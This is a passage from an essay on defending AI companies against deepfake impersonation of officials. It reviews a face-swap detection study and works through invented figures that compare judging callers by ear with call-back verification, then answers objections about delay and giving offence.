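Live face swaps are easier to catch when the detection software can tell the caller to move. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, recorded six volunteers in 108 sessions, 36 with their own faces and 72 with one of two face-swapping programs. The detection system told them to hold still and then make a random series of movements, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face. It missed two of the 72 fake sessions (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine ones (11.1%).

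Turning the head seemed to make fakes easier to detect, while smiling made no clear difference. Covering the face made one program's fakes harder to detect than when the volunteer sat still, perhaps because that program had a setting for hands in front of the face. The common advice to ask a caller to wave a hand in front of his face may therefore give false reassurance. The error rates are rough estimates because there were only six volunteers, all from one broad ethnic group.

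A company could use such a system in a meeting, but it would catch only software that replaces a face, not make-up or a lookalike. Switzerland's cybersecurity office, the NCSC (2026), wrote that fraud using deepfakes of bosses in video conferences was still rare but likely to increase. Firc and colleagues cite a case in which an employee transferred $25 million after a video call with a fake finance chief.

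### A worked example

Suppose a company receives 200 meeting requests a year from people who say they are foreign officials, and two of the requests come from impostors with voice clones. Suppose also that a call-back check catches 95% of impostors and fails to get timely confirmation for 5% of genuine officials, and that each check takes 45 minutes of staff time, including time spent chasing replies. All these figures are invented.

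The first method is to hold every meeting and listen. Staff are assumed to do as well as the listeners in Müller and Choong's experiment, who correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real voices. They make a call-back check only if the voice sounds artificial, and for simplicity that later check is assumed to always give the right answer. The second method is to make a call-back check on all 200 requests before sending an invitation.

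| Result per year | Relying on the ear | Call-back check on every request |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors missed | 2 × 28.8% = 0.58 | 2 × 5% = 0.10 |
| Genuine officials wrongly doubted | 198 × 35.9% = 71 | 198 × 5% = 10 |
| Staff time | 72.5 checks = 54 hours | 200 checks = 150 hours |

Over ten years, staff who judged callers by ear would miss about six of the twenty impostors, while staff who used the call-back check would miss one. Staff judging by ear would catch an average of 1.4 impostors a year but raise about 71 false alarms. About 98% of the callers they found suspicious would be genuine, and they would soon learn to ignore their doubts.

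The call-back check takes 96 more hours a year and stops roughly one extra impostor every two years, so stopping each one takes about 200 hours, or five working weeks. That would be too much time if the meetings were only courtesy calls, but it is easier to justify at a company that can give visitors access to restricted cyber models, or whose staff know about military work.

The comparison makes listening look more effective than it is, for two reasons. Staff can listen only once the meeting has started, and by then even an impostor they catch has learned who deals with the subject and may have heard something useful. The example also assumes that staff are listening for a machine-generated voice. If they asked only whether the voice sounded like the right person, they would miss 1.2 impostors and raise 61 false alarms a year, based on Tang and Groh's figures.

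The 95% figure is invented and is the weakest part of the calculation, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its being exact. The call-back check would do worse than judging callers by ear only if it missed more than 29% of impostors. That could happen if employees regularly called the numbers supplied in the requests.

### The objection that checks offend ministers and cause delay

A minister may resent being asked to prove who he is, and could take his business from OpenAI to a competitor such as Google. Delay can do more serious harm. If hackers are shutting down a power grid, the defenders may need help within the hour, and a company that waits until the next morning for an embassy to answer may respond too late to help.

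A company can check a caller's identity with little risk of offending the minister, because the minister doesn't have to take part. Assistants already agree on the time, subject and participants, so they can confirm the request through a known number in the same conversation. Umerov had asked his partners to make such checks, so he could hardly have complained if OpenAI had made one.

Applying the same rule to everybody is also more polite than relying on suspicion, because an assistant can say "we confirm every meeting this way" without accusing anyone. In the worked example, staff who judged callers by how they sounded would wrongly doubt 71 genuine officials a year. People with unusual accents or poor connections might well be overrepresented among them.

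When a company signs an agreement with a government, the two sides can exchange several emergency contacts and decide who may request help. A check during an attack might then take two minutes. The Daybreak agreement was an obvious occasion to do this with Ukraine. If a request comes from someone who isn't on the agreed list, the company can call someone who is. Meanwhile, it can give the caller any advice it would be willing to publish.

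A genuine official from a small or badly organised government would still wait longer than one from Germany, because his government may not answer its phones. The company could make an exception for him, but a senior employee should have to approve it and record the reason, because an impostor will also say that the matter is urgent and his office is closed. The supposed Umerov wanted to discuss future cooperation, which was not urgent, and OpenAI could have had that conversation a day later.
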